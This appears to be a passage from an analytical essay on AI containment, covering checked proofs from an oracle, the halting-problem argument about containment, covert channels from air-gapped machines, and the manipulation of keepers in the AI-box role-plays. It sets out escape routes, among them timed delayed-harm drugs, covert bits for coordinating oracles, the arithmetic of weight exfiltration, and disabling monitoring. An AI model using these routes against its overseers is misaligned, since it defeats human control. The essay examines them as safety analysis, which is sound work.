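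Ordinary written proofs offer much less protection. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research-level problems was hard to establish without expert review. In August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten results filled 249 pages and took about $2,000 of computing, and each came with a Lean proof.

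The October release was much larger, and only about 42 percent of its main results had a Lean proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and a day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while other coverage credits outside experts.

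A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a formal checker will reject the step that depends on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that more than half of the proofs lack Lean verification, and that he expects some of these to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

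These releases are good evidence that checked answers can be useful. They include proofs that people had failed to find for years, and readers of the Lean versions don't have to trust the model that wrote them. Checking can also take much less time than solving. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI reported spending 88 hours on its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours on formalising and verifying it. The releases are weaker evidence that checking makes answers safe, because nobody has shown that this model was trying to deceive its readers. Readers also can't rely on a developer to release only what a machine has checked. OpenAI published the unchecked manuscripts alongside the checked ones, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend said it should have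 announced the verified ones first.

A system confined to checked proofs could still exert some influence by choosing which problems to leave unsolved. If it were given 4,000 problems and could solve them all, it could choose any of 2<sup>4000</sup> sets of theorems for people to learn, which is more than the number of different pages that could be written in English. Most such choices look harmless, but even a true theorem can be dangerous if, for example, it shows how to break the encryption that banks use.

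### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, but people still have to decide whether that is the statement they meant. Suppose someone wants to settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and forgets to write "greater than 2". A system could refute that version by pointing to the number 2, and Lean would accept the refutation, but the actual conjecture would remain open. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 minus 5 equals 0, and a statement that looks familiar to a mathematician may mean something slightly different from what they expect.

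The research organisation Epoch AI is confident in a Lean proof only if the problem is stated correctly. Epoch took 50 of the statements in its set of 68 formal problems from an existing Google project and had an AI write the other 18. The statements are fairly simple and have passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that they may contain errors. The keepers of a confined superintelligence would want to write the statement themselves or study every definition in it. That is still far less work than checking the proof, since the statement may take a few lines and the proof many pages.

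Formal checking also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. These gaps make an oracle's answers less useful, but they are much less dangerous than a poison pill.

### Technology and policy

Formal proof has some uses outside pure mathematics. Engineers use it to show that a program or chip design meets a written specification, and an oracle could supply a program together with its proof. The proof guarantees only the properties in the specification. If the specification covers the program's answers but not its running time, the program could pass the check and still leak data through its timing.

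The specification for a drug or a new machine would have to include a model of the world, and people don't have a complete one. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part without making a mistake and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know. A formal proof based on thirteenth-century physics wouldn't help them, because it would leave out the same laws.

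People already rely on trials instead of proofs when they use drugs and machines that nobody fully understands. This works reasonably well because the designers are usually trying to avoid harm, so a molecule that passes a two-year trial is unlikely to contain a danger that begins in the third year. A hostile system that knew the length of the trial could deliberately choose a molecule whose danger begins after it ends. Longer trials and small first batches would make this harder, but would also sacrifice some of the speed that made the oracle attractive.

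Policy is harder to check than technology because people disagree about what counts as success, they change their behaviour when they learn of the policy, and a government can't test it on a copy of the country first. An oracle could still help by finding arithmetic mistakes in a budget or pointing to public records that officials had overlooked. Officials could check that work, but it is much more limited than a policy plan, which they would have to take on trust.

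A checked proof that some new AI design is safe to release might be significant enough to count against Yudkowsky's claim. The keepers could test every step without trusting the oracle, and then build a system that needed no box. But a checker needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has yet written one that captures what people mean by a safe AI.

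## The proof that containment is incomputable

Suppose someone defined harm exactly. An AI's keepers might then hope for a program that could read any AI's code and determine whether running it would hurt anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can do this correctly for every AI. The proof is short and depends on a result about computers that Alan Turing published in 1936.

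### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. For some programs, nobody knows which they will do. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop if Goldbach's conjecture is false and run forever if the conjecture is true. Running it may turn up a counterexample, but running it for a million years without finding one would not prove that it never stops.

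Turing showed that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, called Halt, a programmer could use it to write a second program, called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. It then loops forever if Halt outputs yes, and stops if Halt outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

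Computer scientists call a yes/no question undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Many instances may still be easy. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applied the halting problem to machine ethics, notes that an algorithm can answer correctly for some inputs even though it must fail on infinitely many others.

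### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm takes a program R and its input D, and answers whether running R on D will harm humans. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. Control then blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. The proof that Harm can't exist uses a third program, HaltHarm, and goes as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
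2. Let HaltHarm run T on I in isolation and then, if that run ever finishes, carry out a routine that harms people.
3. The isolated run can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer also tells us whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A working Control can't exist either, because anyone could read off Harm's answer from whether Control let the program run.

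Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The combined program is then safe only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would require settling a famous open problem.

The theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

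### Predicting harm and preventing it

In this proof, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Containment therefore means judging in advance whether a run would be harmful, and has little to do with walls around a computer. The paper even supposes that people can hold a superintelligence securely while experts test it. The question is then whether the experts could verify that it was harmless enough to release.

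The publicity for the paper left out much of this. In a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

A monitor can contain HaltHarm even though inspecting the program in advance cannot always determine whether it is safe. HaltHarm becomes dangerous only when it reaches the harmful routine, so a monitor that stops it there prevents the harm without determining whether T halts. Pérez-Acle proves a general version of this result. Monitoring a program will catch every violation of a ban on a specified action, but it cannot establish for every safe program that no violation will ever occur.

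The monitor works because the proof treats harm as an explicit operation. This assumption makes the inspector's task easier, which strengthens the theorem, since an inspector that can't predict a clearly labelled harmful step is unlikely to do better with a vague one. But it also makes the theorem less applicable to the cases people worry about. When an oracle prints the formula of a drug that injures people years later, no step in the program is labelled "harm", so a monitor has nothing to stop. Even if the halting problem could be solved, people still wouldn't know enough about the drug.

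### Every program and one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied to the paper in February 2021, soon after it appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* traces the core of the argument to the logician Henry Rice in 1953, and objects that developers only need to judge the program they have built, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise predict every day what particular programs will do, and have formally verified an operating system.

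Even on the futility side, *On Controllability of AI* grants that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs".

An example from the paper now illustrates CSER's point. To show how hard inspection can be, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, tiny idealised computers that write as many symbols as possible before halting. At the time, mathematicians knew the exact answer only for machines with fewer than five internal states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settled a closely related question, how long a five-state machine can run before it halts. Its computer-checked proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, so a five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still going after that will never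 stop. The proof didn't need a general method for deciding whether programs halt. But a five-state machine is a very small program, and nobody had determined a new value of this kind for over 40 years.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that developers could stick to programs they can verify. They answered that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input, so current methods could not verify it. CSER replied that developers could build an AI, even one better than people at everything people do, that does not run arbitrary programs inside itself.

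The incomputability argument does apply to some single systems. If one fixed machine will run whatever program its input contains, and may then do harm depending on the result, no algorithm can correctly predict its behaviour for all inputs. But this requires that the program's result be able to trigger the harmful act. A machine that runs any program but can only display the result is just as general, and its keepers know that it will never perform an operation it doesn't have. Writing a program in a general language doesn't make it unpredictable either, as the verified operating system shows.

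CSER conceded that a complex AI may still have consequences that nobody can foresee in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk. Its reply rebuts an argument that safety is impossible, but gives little reason to think safety is easy.

### Rice's theorem and recognising superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem but state it too broadly, as the claim that no algorithm can decide any property that some programs have and others lack. Some Turing machines have a hundred states and others don't, and an algorithm can check this by counting. Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs.

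*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that intelligence is not a property of that kind, because speed matters too. A chatbot that took a year to answer each question would hardly seem intelligent, however good its answers were. Containment may also depend on how a program works, since a program can leak a secret without including it in its answer. If so, Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that either property is undecidable. The paper conjectures that containment is undecidable anyway. The objection doesn't affect the proof with HaltHarm, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

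### A controller that may refuse

A controller that blocks every program contains every system, including a superintelligence, and fails the paper's definition only because it also blocks harmless runs. The theorem is therefore a restatement of the dilemma that a perfectly safe box is useless, but it does not establish how much usefulness the keepers have to give up.

Containment may require giving up very little. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can keep a checkable list of programs to admit, none of them forbidden, if it doesn't have to admit every safe program. Linux already has such a gatekeeper, the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe. Any such list will leave out some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. A reliable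 gatekeeper will never certify this program, so the program never does the forbidden thing. It is therefore safe but will always be refused, though little is lost by refusing it.

Pérez-Acle also tried cautious checkers on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. The checkers classified 98.2 percent of them as safe or unsafe and made no errors. This is encouraging for small programs, but a modern neural network has billions of parameters, and a checker that allowed only what it could prove safe might block nearly everything useful such a network could do. Whether it would is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't help answer.

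Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible. In the best case, people will have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they judge whether a machine is harmful. The paper doesn't distinguish between blocking a safe run and approving a harmful one. A controller that refuses whenever it can't determine whether a run is harmful can make only the first kind of error and never approve a harmful run. If it approves in those cases instead, some of its errors can be harmful runs, and a hostile system would look for them.

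Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, gave a different reason for pessimism in the Max Planck Society press release. Keepers might not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had already stopped to contain the AI. That would be alarming if the AI were running in the meantime. If the keepers leave it switched off until the analysis ends, an analysis that never ends prevents them from using the AI but does no harm.

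### What a time limit solves

The halting problem is undecidable only because it has no time limit. If keepers switch every program off after a fixed number of steps, they can find out whether a program halts or does something forbidden within that limit by first running it in isolation for the same number of steps. For example, a program might square one whole number per step, starting from 1, and do something forbidden when it reaches a square above a million, which happens at step 1,001. Keepers with a limit of 1,000 steps would see nothing forbidden in the test and correctly approve the program, while those with a limit of 2,000 steps would catch it.

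Checking a program may take as long as running it. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take roughly the whole time limit on at least some programs. The hard case is again a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the verdict, so any early verdict is wrong. In a simulation with eight checkers, only the one that ran such programs for the full time judged them correctly at every limit.

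*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a standard neural network with inputs of a fixed size always halts, so in principle somebody could test it on every possible input. But an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has around 10<sup>301</sup> possible values, far too many to test. A language model that runs in a loop as an agent may also never halt, unless its developers cap the number of steps.

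Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the limits on verification apply even though real computers are finite. The paper accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Keepers could forbid such changes or check again after each one. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing and repeated checks among the available strategies, and says each sacrifices generality, speed or certainty. Those are real drawbacks, but they don't make confinement futile.

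A time limit also doesn't define harm. Melo and colleagues stress that guaranteed halting makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned, and that somebody still has to supply the function that judges its outputs. A time limit doesn't restrict what happens after the program stops, either. If the oracle's answer is a drug formula, the keepers would have to simulate both the oracle and the patients to find any delayed harm.

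### What the proof adds to the case for futility

The proof hardly depends on intelligence. It needs a machine that can run any program and then do something harmful, and an old home computer connected to a dangerous device would qualify, apart from its limited memory. If the theorem showed that nobody can contain a superintelligence, it would also show that nobody can contain the home computer. Alfonseca and colleagues come close to saying this when they observe that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but it depends on what such a system could do and might want, which are questions outside computability theory.

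The proof rules out a procedure that clears every safe system and stops every dangerous one. This matters most to people who plan to test a system and then release it. They will have to reject some safe systems, tolerate some mistakes, or build a system that is easier to check. The theorem doesn't show that any particular superintelligence would escape, or even that nobody could guarantee its confinement.

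## Side channels and covert channels

A running computer draws power, warms the room, makes some noise and gives off faint radio waves. Its builders choose the intended outputs, such as the screen and the network port, but nobody lists all its other effects on its surroundings. One argument for futility is that a superintelligence would search for a physical effect that it could control and that reached the outside world, and a strong enough search would find one the builders had missed. Isolation by design would then fail, because designers can only block the channels they know about.

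An outside attacker could exploit a side channel, such as power use that reveals part of a secret key, but a confined system would need a covert channel to send a message.

Every computer almost certainly has effects that nobody listed. The argument also assumes that a confined system could find and control one of them, and that someone or something outside could use the result. The evidence for those two assumptions is more mixed.

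### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described three kinds of channel through which a confined program might leak data. Storage channels are places, such as shared files, where the program can leave data for somebody outside to read later. Legitimate channels include the bill for its use, and covert channels include its effect on how busy the computer is. Lampson had in mind programs that share a computer, but heat and radio waves can also serve as covert channels.

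He observed that a covert channel can work even if the effect is tiny. With a suitable encoding, information gets through reliably however small the effect is, provided it isn't zero, although the rate may be very low. Claude Shannon's theory of communication shows how low. In the standard textbook case, a channel can carry at most

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

bits per second, where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If B is 1,000 and the signal is as strong as the noise, C is 1,000 bits per second. If the keepers weaken the signal to a thousandth of the noise, about 1.4 bits per second remain. If they weaken it by another factor of a thousand, about one bit gets through every twelve minutes, and a message of 8,000 bits takes two months. The rate never reaches zero, so nobody can promise perfect isolation, but keepers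 may not need it.

Lampson doubted that anyone could be sure of finding every channel, but he thought their number was finite, and he tried to show that people could write a trustworthy supervisor, the software that runs a machine's other programs. Under his rule of "masking", the customer decides what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, and the supervisor enforces the decision, slowing the program down if necessary. An AI's keepers could apply the same rule by making its computer work at a constant pace. Heat, fan noise and power use all depend on how hard the machine is working, so a steady pace would weaken all three as channels, along with any unlisted effect with the same cause.

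Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975 and, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", whereas closing the other two kinds of channel has little effect on performance. A company that sells computing time might well refuse to accept that slowdown, but it is a fairly modest sacrifice for somebody testing a possibly dangerous superintelligence.

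### The evolved radio

Writers who believe that a strong search will find an effect that nobody listed often cite an experiment with evolved circuits, described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Layzell wanted a 25,000-hertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally use a capacitor for the timing, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted a design without any. He gave ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to an evolutionary algorithm, which generates candidate designs, keeps those that score best and varies them to make the next generation. The algorithm built and tested every candidate in real hardware.

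The score, or fitness, of a circuit whose frequency was above 60 hertz was

a + k × (f<sub>min</sub>/f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k a constant. The second term rewards a steady signal close to the target. Below 60 hertz the score was just a, so a circuit could earn something for producing strong noise. Layzell had included this reward because transistors hardly ever start to oscillate by chance, and evolution needed something to begin with. Each test took 20 samples over two thousandths of a second, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

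Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and jumped about in frequency. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and the waves stayed stable just long enough to pass the test. Metal tracks on the circuit board had served as an aerial.

Retellings tend to embellish this result. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) does so in its headline. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, which notes that Bostrom alludes to the story, says the system took another route instead of building an oscillator, though half of the runs did build one. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that the circuit earned a "near-perfect"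 score, but Bird and Layzell claim only a high one. No circuit tuned in to a station or decoded a broadcast. Bird and Layzell put the word "radio" in quotation marks in their abstract, and an amplifier that picks up interference is perhaps a better description.

The experiment is still good evidence that a search can find physical effects its designers did not plan for. The algorithm was given no information about physics, and radio was not the only effect it found. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as a working part, and stopped when somebody unplugged it. Others oscillated until somebody disconnected a nearby soldering iron from the mains. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of evolution "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour".

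The experiment with the evolved circuit is much weaker evidence that a confined program could send a message. The radio waves travelled into the circuit, and nobody outside received anything from it. The algorithm could also rewire the circuit's transistors, whereas an ordinary program can't rewire the processor it runs on. The researchers had also deliberately dropped the design rules that engineers use to keep components from affecting each other. Dharna and colleagues themselves say the result was possible only because the circuit evolved in physical hardware, not in a simulation.

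The algorithm also had a score for every candidate, so it detected any accidental improvement at once and kept it for the next generation. A confined system trying to reach someone through an unknown channel usually has no such score, because it can't tell whether anyone has received the signal. It would have to work out the channel from what it knew about its hardware and surroundings. A superintelligence might manage that, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

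Dharna and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that a system able to achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended sandbox "will do so". But ten of Layzell's runs had access to the same radio waves and produced the oscillator he wanted. A more plausible warning is that some of the solutions a search finds will reach outside the sandbox, and that people may not notice which ones until they look closely. The solutions in this case were also fragile. Replacing the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent.

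### Leaks from computers with no network connection

Security researchers have run hostile software on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection, and measured how fast a nearby receiver could recover data from their outgoing signals. *LED-it-GO* (2017) collects rates from a number of these experiments, and *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) covers several more types of signal. The third column of the table shows how long it would take to send 256 bits, a common length for an encryption key, at the highest rate.

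| Type of signal | Measured rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1 to 4,800 bits per second | 0.05 seconds | *LED-it-GO* |
| Light | 15 to 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | *LED-it-GO* |
| Sound | 0.25 to about 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | *LED-it-GO* |
| Magnetic field | about 5 to 43 bits per second | 6 seconds | Park and colleagues |
| Power line | 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | Park and colleagues |
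| Vibration | 0.5 bits per second | 8.5 minutes | Park and colleagues |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | *LED-it-GO* |

Unlike the evolved radio, these experiments show that covert channels out of ordinary computers exist. The reported rates vary a good deal and are mostly the best that researchers achieved under favourable conditions. *LED-it-GO* reports up to 4,000 bits per second for one kind of light signal, while the survey reports that the same kind takes 10 to 100 seconds to send 256 bits, or at most about 26 bits per second. Park and colleagues assume that nothing interferes with the transmission. They warn that an attacker who also has to stay hidden will often achieve much lower rates, so sending the data may take from a few minutes to several days.

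The security company ESET (2021) examined all 17 sets of malicious software it knew of for attacking air-gapped networks. All of them moved data on USB drives, and ESET found no actual or suspected case of covert physical transmission. This is decent evidence that physical covert channels are inconvenient for people who can use a USB drive. It's weaker evidence that nobody has used these channels, because, as Lampson pointed out, a leak generally leaves the victim with no sign that it happened. A confined AI may have no drive to use, which would make physical covert channels more attractive to it.

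The AI has one advantage over the spies, who must first get their software onto the isolated machine, because it is already there. How much it could do depends on what its operators let it run. A language model that only writes text performs much the same calculations for every word, so it has little control over the hardware. A system that can write and run its own programs has far more.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) acknowledge that improvised radios may seem unlikely, and they worry more about ordinary bugs. Every major sandboxing product they examined (software that isolates other software) had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The reported breakouts of recent models also went through ordinary networks. Babcock and colleagues add that disconnecting a computer from the internet does not stop an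 AI from falsifying its own tests, disabling the monitoring or making lasting changes to the hardware.

### From an emission to a message

An emission from a confined machine becomes a message only if there is a receiver outside, the sender and receiver share an encoding, the channel has enough capacity, and nobody notices and stops the transmission. In Lampson's confinement problem, the program's owner meets the first two conditions, because he is waiting outside for the data and knows the encoding from having written the program. A confined superintelligence has no such partner unless it finds one.

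Keepers can do the most about the receiver. They can keep phones and other computers out of the building, put the machine behind thick walls and leave a wide empty space around it. Park and colleagues note that shielding against radio doesn't stop every other type of signal, so a single barrier isn't enough. But most signals, including ones nobody has thought of, get weaker with distance. This is the best reply to the claim that designers can only block the channels they know about.

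A sender and receiver don't always have to agree on a code in advance. The message could be in plain English or in a data format that many devices already use. Two copies of the same AI in separate boxes might also settle on the same code independently, because they reason in the same way. The sender would still have trouble finding out whether its message had arrived. Of the 16 methods that Park and colleagues compare, 13 work in only one direction.

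Longer covert messages are harder to hide. Park and colleagues note that hostile software uses a noticeable amount of the machine's resources while it transmits, which may give it away. But keepers who don't know the code may be unable to tell a hidden message from ordinary noise. They would do better to restrict how much the machine's activity can vary, as Lampson proposed, than to try to interpret every fluctuation.

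### How much would get through

Suppose the system tries to send out a copy of its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. At 1,000 bits per second, which is faster than most of the channels in the table, sending it takes 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 254 years. Even at 4,800 bits per second, it takes 53 years. A message of 8,000 bits, about a thousand characters of plain text, takes eight seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

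A short message can do a lot of damage. If thieves have already copied a company's encrypted files, a 256-bit key lets them read everything. One bit may be enough for two AIs to coordinate. Asking several oracles the same question and comparing their answers depends on the oracles having no contact, and a single covert bit could tell one oracle which of two lies another had chosen. Even slow channels therefore threaten secrecy and the separation between systems long before they allow a system to escape. For the same reason, time limits protect better against escape than against leaks. If keepers shut the machine down after an hour, a channel of 1,000 bits per second will have carried less than a millionth of the model, but those 3.6 million bits are enough for about 150 pages of text.

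Compression would shorten the 254 years, but storing each parameter in half a byte only cuts the time to 127 years. To get out within a year, the system would have to shrink to about four gigabytes, roughly 1/250 of its original size. Useful models of that size already exist, but they are much less capable than the largest ones. A superintelligence might be able to design a small successor that kept most of its abilities, but nobody knows how small such a successor could be.

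A faster channel would help more, but to send the whole model in a month, the system would need about three million bits per second, over 600 times the highest rate in the table. Using many machines at once might make up some of the difference. A thousand computers that each sent 1,000 bits per second could finish in about three months, provided that the receiver could tell their signals apart. The risk is therefore greater in a large data centre than with a single machine. An ordinary network connection of 100 million bits per second could send the model in only 22 hours, so an overlooked cable poses a far greater risk of leaking the weights than radio or heat.

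Outside help could make most of the transmission unnecessary. If someone outside already had an earlier version of the model, the system would only have to send the changes. Instead of its weights, it could also send a program for training a new system. A million-byte program would take a little over two hours to send at 1,000 bits per second, though the recipient would need enormous computing power and the right data to use it.

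A helper inside the building could carry the model out. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists a USB device brought in by a user as one way for data to leave an air-gapped network. The trillion-parameter model is one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

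## Manipulation of the human operators

According to the argument from manipulation, a superintelligence could persuade one of its keepers to carry it out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, using only the text they had agreed to read. It wouldn't need a software bug or an overlooked radio signal, so better engineering of the box would not be enough to stop it.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

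1. At least one person is able to let the system out.
2. There is something the system could say that would lead that person to do so.
3. A superintelligence understands people better than they understand themselves, so it can work out what to say.
4. The system has some goal that getting out would serve.
5. So somebody will let it out.

The operators decide who can open the box, and the system's goals determine whether it has a reason to leave. Most of the dispute is about two other premises, that some words would persuade a person with access to let the system out and that a superintelligence would find them.

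### Promises and weaknesses

Chalmers describes two ways a confined superintelligence could manipulate its keepers, by promising cures or by reverse-engineering human psychology. The keepers need a different defence against each. If the system promises a cure, they can ask for the formula and test it while the system stays confined. But a message built from a detailed model of the reader might not look like an offer or even an argument, so the keepers might not know what to refuse. Chalmers gives little evidence that such messages exist, though a footnote refers readers to Yudkowsky's role-plays.

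Yudkowsky makes a fuller case in item 36 of *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, where he applies his air conditioner example to the mind. People understand their own brains poorly, and brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages. A superintelligence might use regularities of the brain that nobody has discovered, and then a keeper could see its whole strategy and still not understand why it worked. Yudkowsky concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems, because "the human operators are not secure systems". In item 20 he adds that people who rate an AI's answers make regular, predictable errors, which an attacker can exploit.

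Most of these reactions give an attacker little control over what a person does. Someone looking at two equal lines may see one as longer and still trust a ruler. An afterimage fades in seconds and doesn't affect anyone's decisions. Psychosis and mania do change behaviour, but nobody knows how to cause them reliably with text or steer the person afterwards. Yudkowsky could reply that our ignorance is his point, since a thirteenth-century engineer would not have known how to cool a room either. That is a good reason for keepers to be cautious, but it doesn't establish that text can control them, because our ignorance is equally compatible with there being no way to do it.

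### A million times faster

In 1993, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over a period of years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This argument doesn't require any hidden weakness in the human brain.

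At that rate, one day for the masters is a million days for the prisoner, or about 2,700 years. A master who takes 90 seconds to type a reply gives the prisoner almost three years to prepare the next message. The prisoner has about 228 years to think during a two-hour conversation, enough to draft an answer to every reply the master seems likely to make.

But the prisoner learns no more about the master in those 228 years than the master reveals in two hours. If the master replies every 90 seconds, the prisoner gets 80 replies and has to guess everything else. Someone who studied 80 short messages for centuries would probably stop learning anything new from them long before the end. The keepers can also slow the machine down.

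Vinge calls a fast mind of roughly human quality "weakly superhuman" and doubts that we can learn much about stronger minds by imagining faster ones. He asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. Speed might also not help his imagined prisoner if no human-level mind could find words that would persuade a particular keeper.

The prisoner in his example doesn't have to ask for release. The masters follow its advice because it looks useful, as Alice does when she builds the machine in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, and they may never have to decide whether to open the box. A keeper who had learned to refuse every request for release would be no safer against such advice.

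### Yudkowsky's role-plays

Sceptics often told Yudkowsky that a human gatekeeper could simply refuse to let an AI out. In 2002 he offered to test this in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. He would play the AI, the sceptic would play the gatekeeper, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the sceptic had not let him out by the end. He ran the test with Nathan Russell for $10 in March and with David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out.

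The players in these two games had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote more detailed rules afterwards, and several of them help the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or other real-world inducements. Tricks don't count, because the gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. The AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape.

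Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and can't threaten to destroy the AI for arguing. There is only one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to release the AI. The AI player also decides the result of any test of the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has delivered one, and the gatekeeper can't claim that it killed the patients. People guarding a real AI could test the cure.

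In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three further games against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Even if his opponents had been a random sample, that record would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

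Other people have since played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and claims that winning as the AI is much easier than most people assume. Another player wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. But in the discussion under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, one gatekeeper claims never to have lost. These reports don't provide a reliable success rate, because players choose their own opponents and decide which games to write about.

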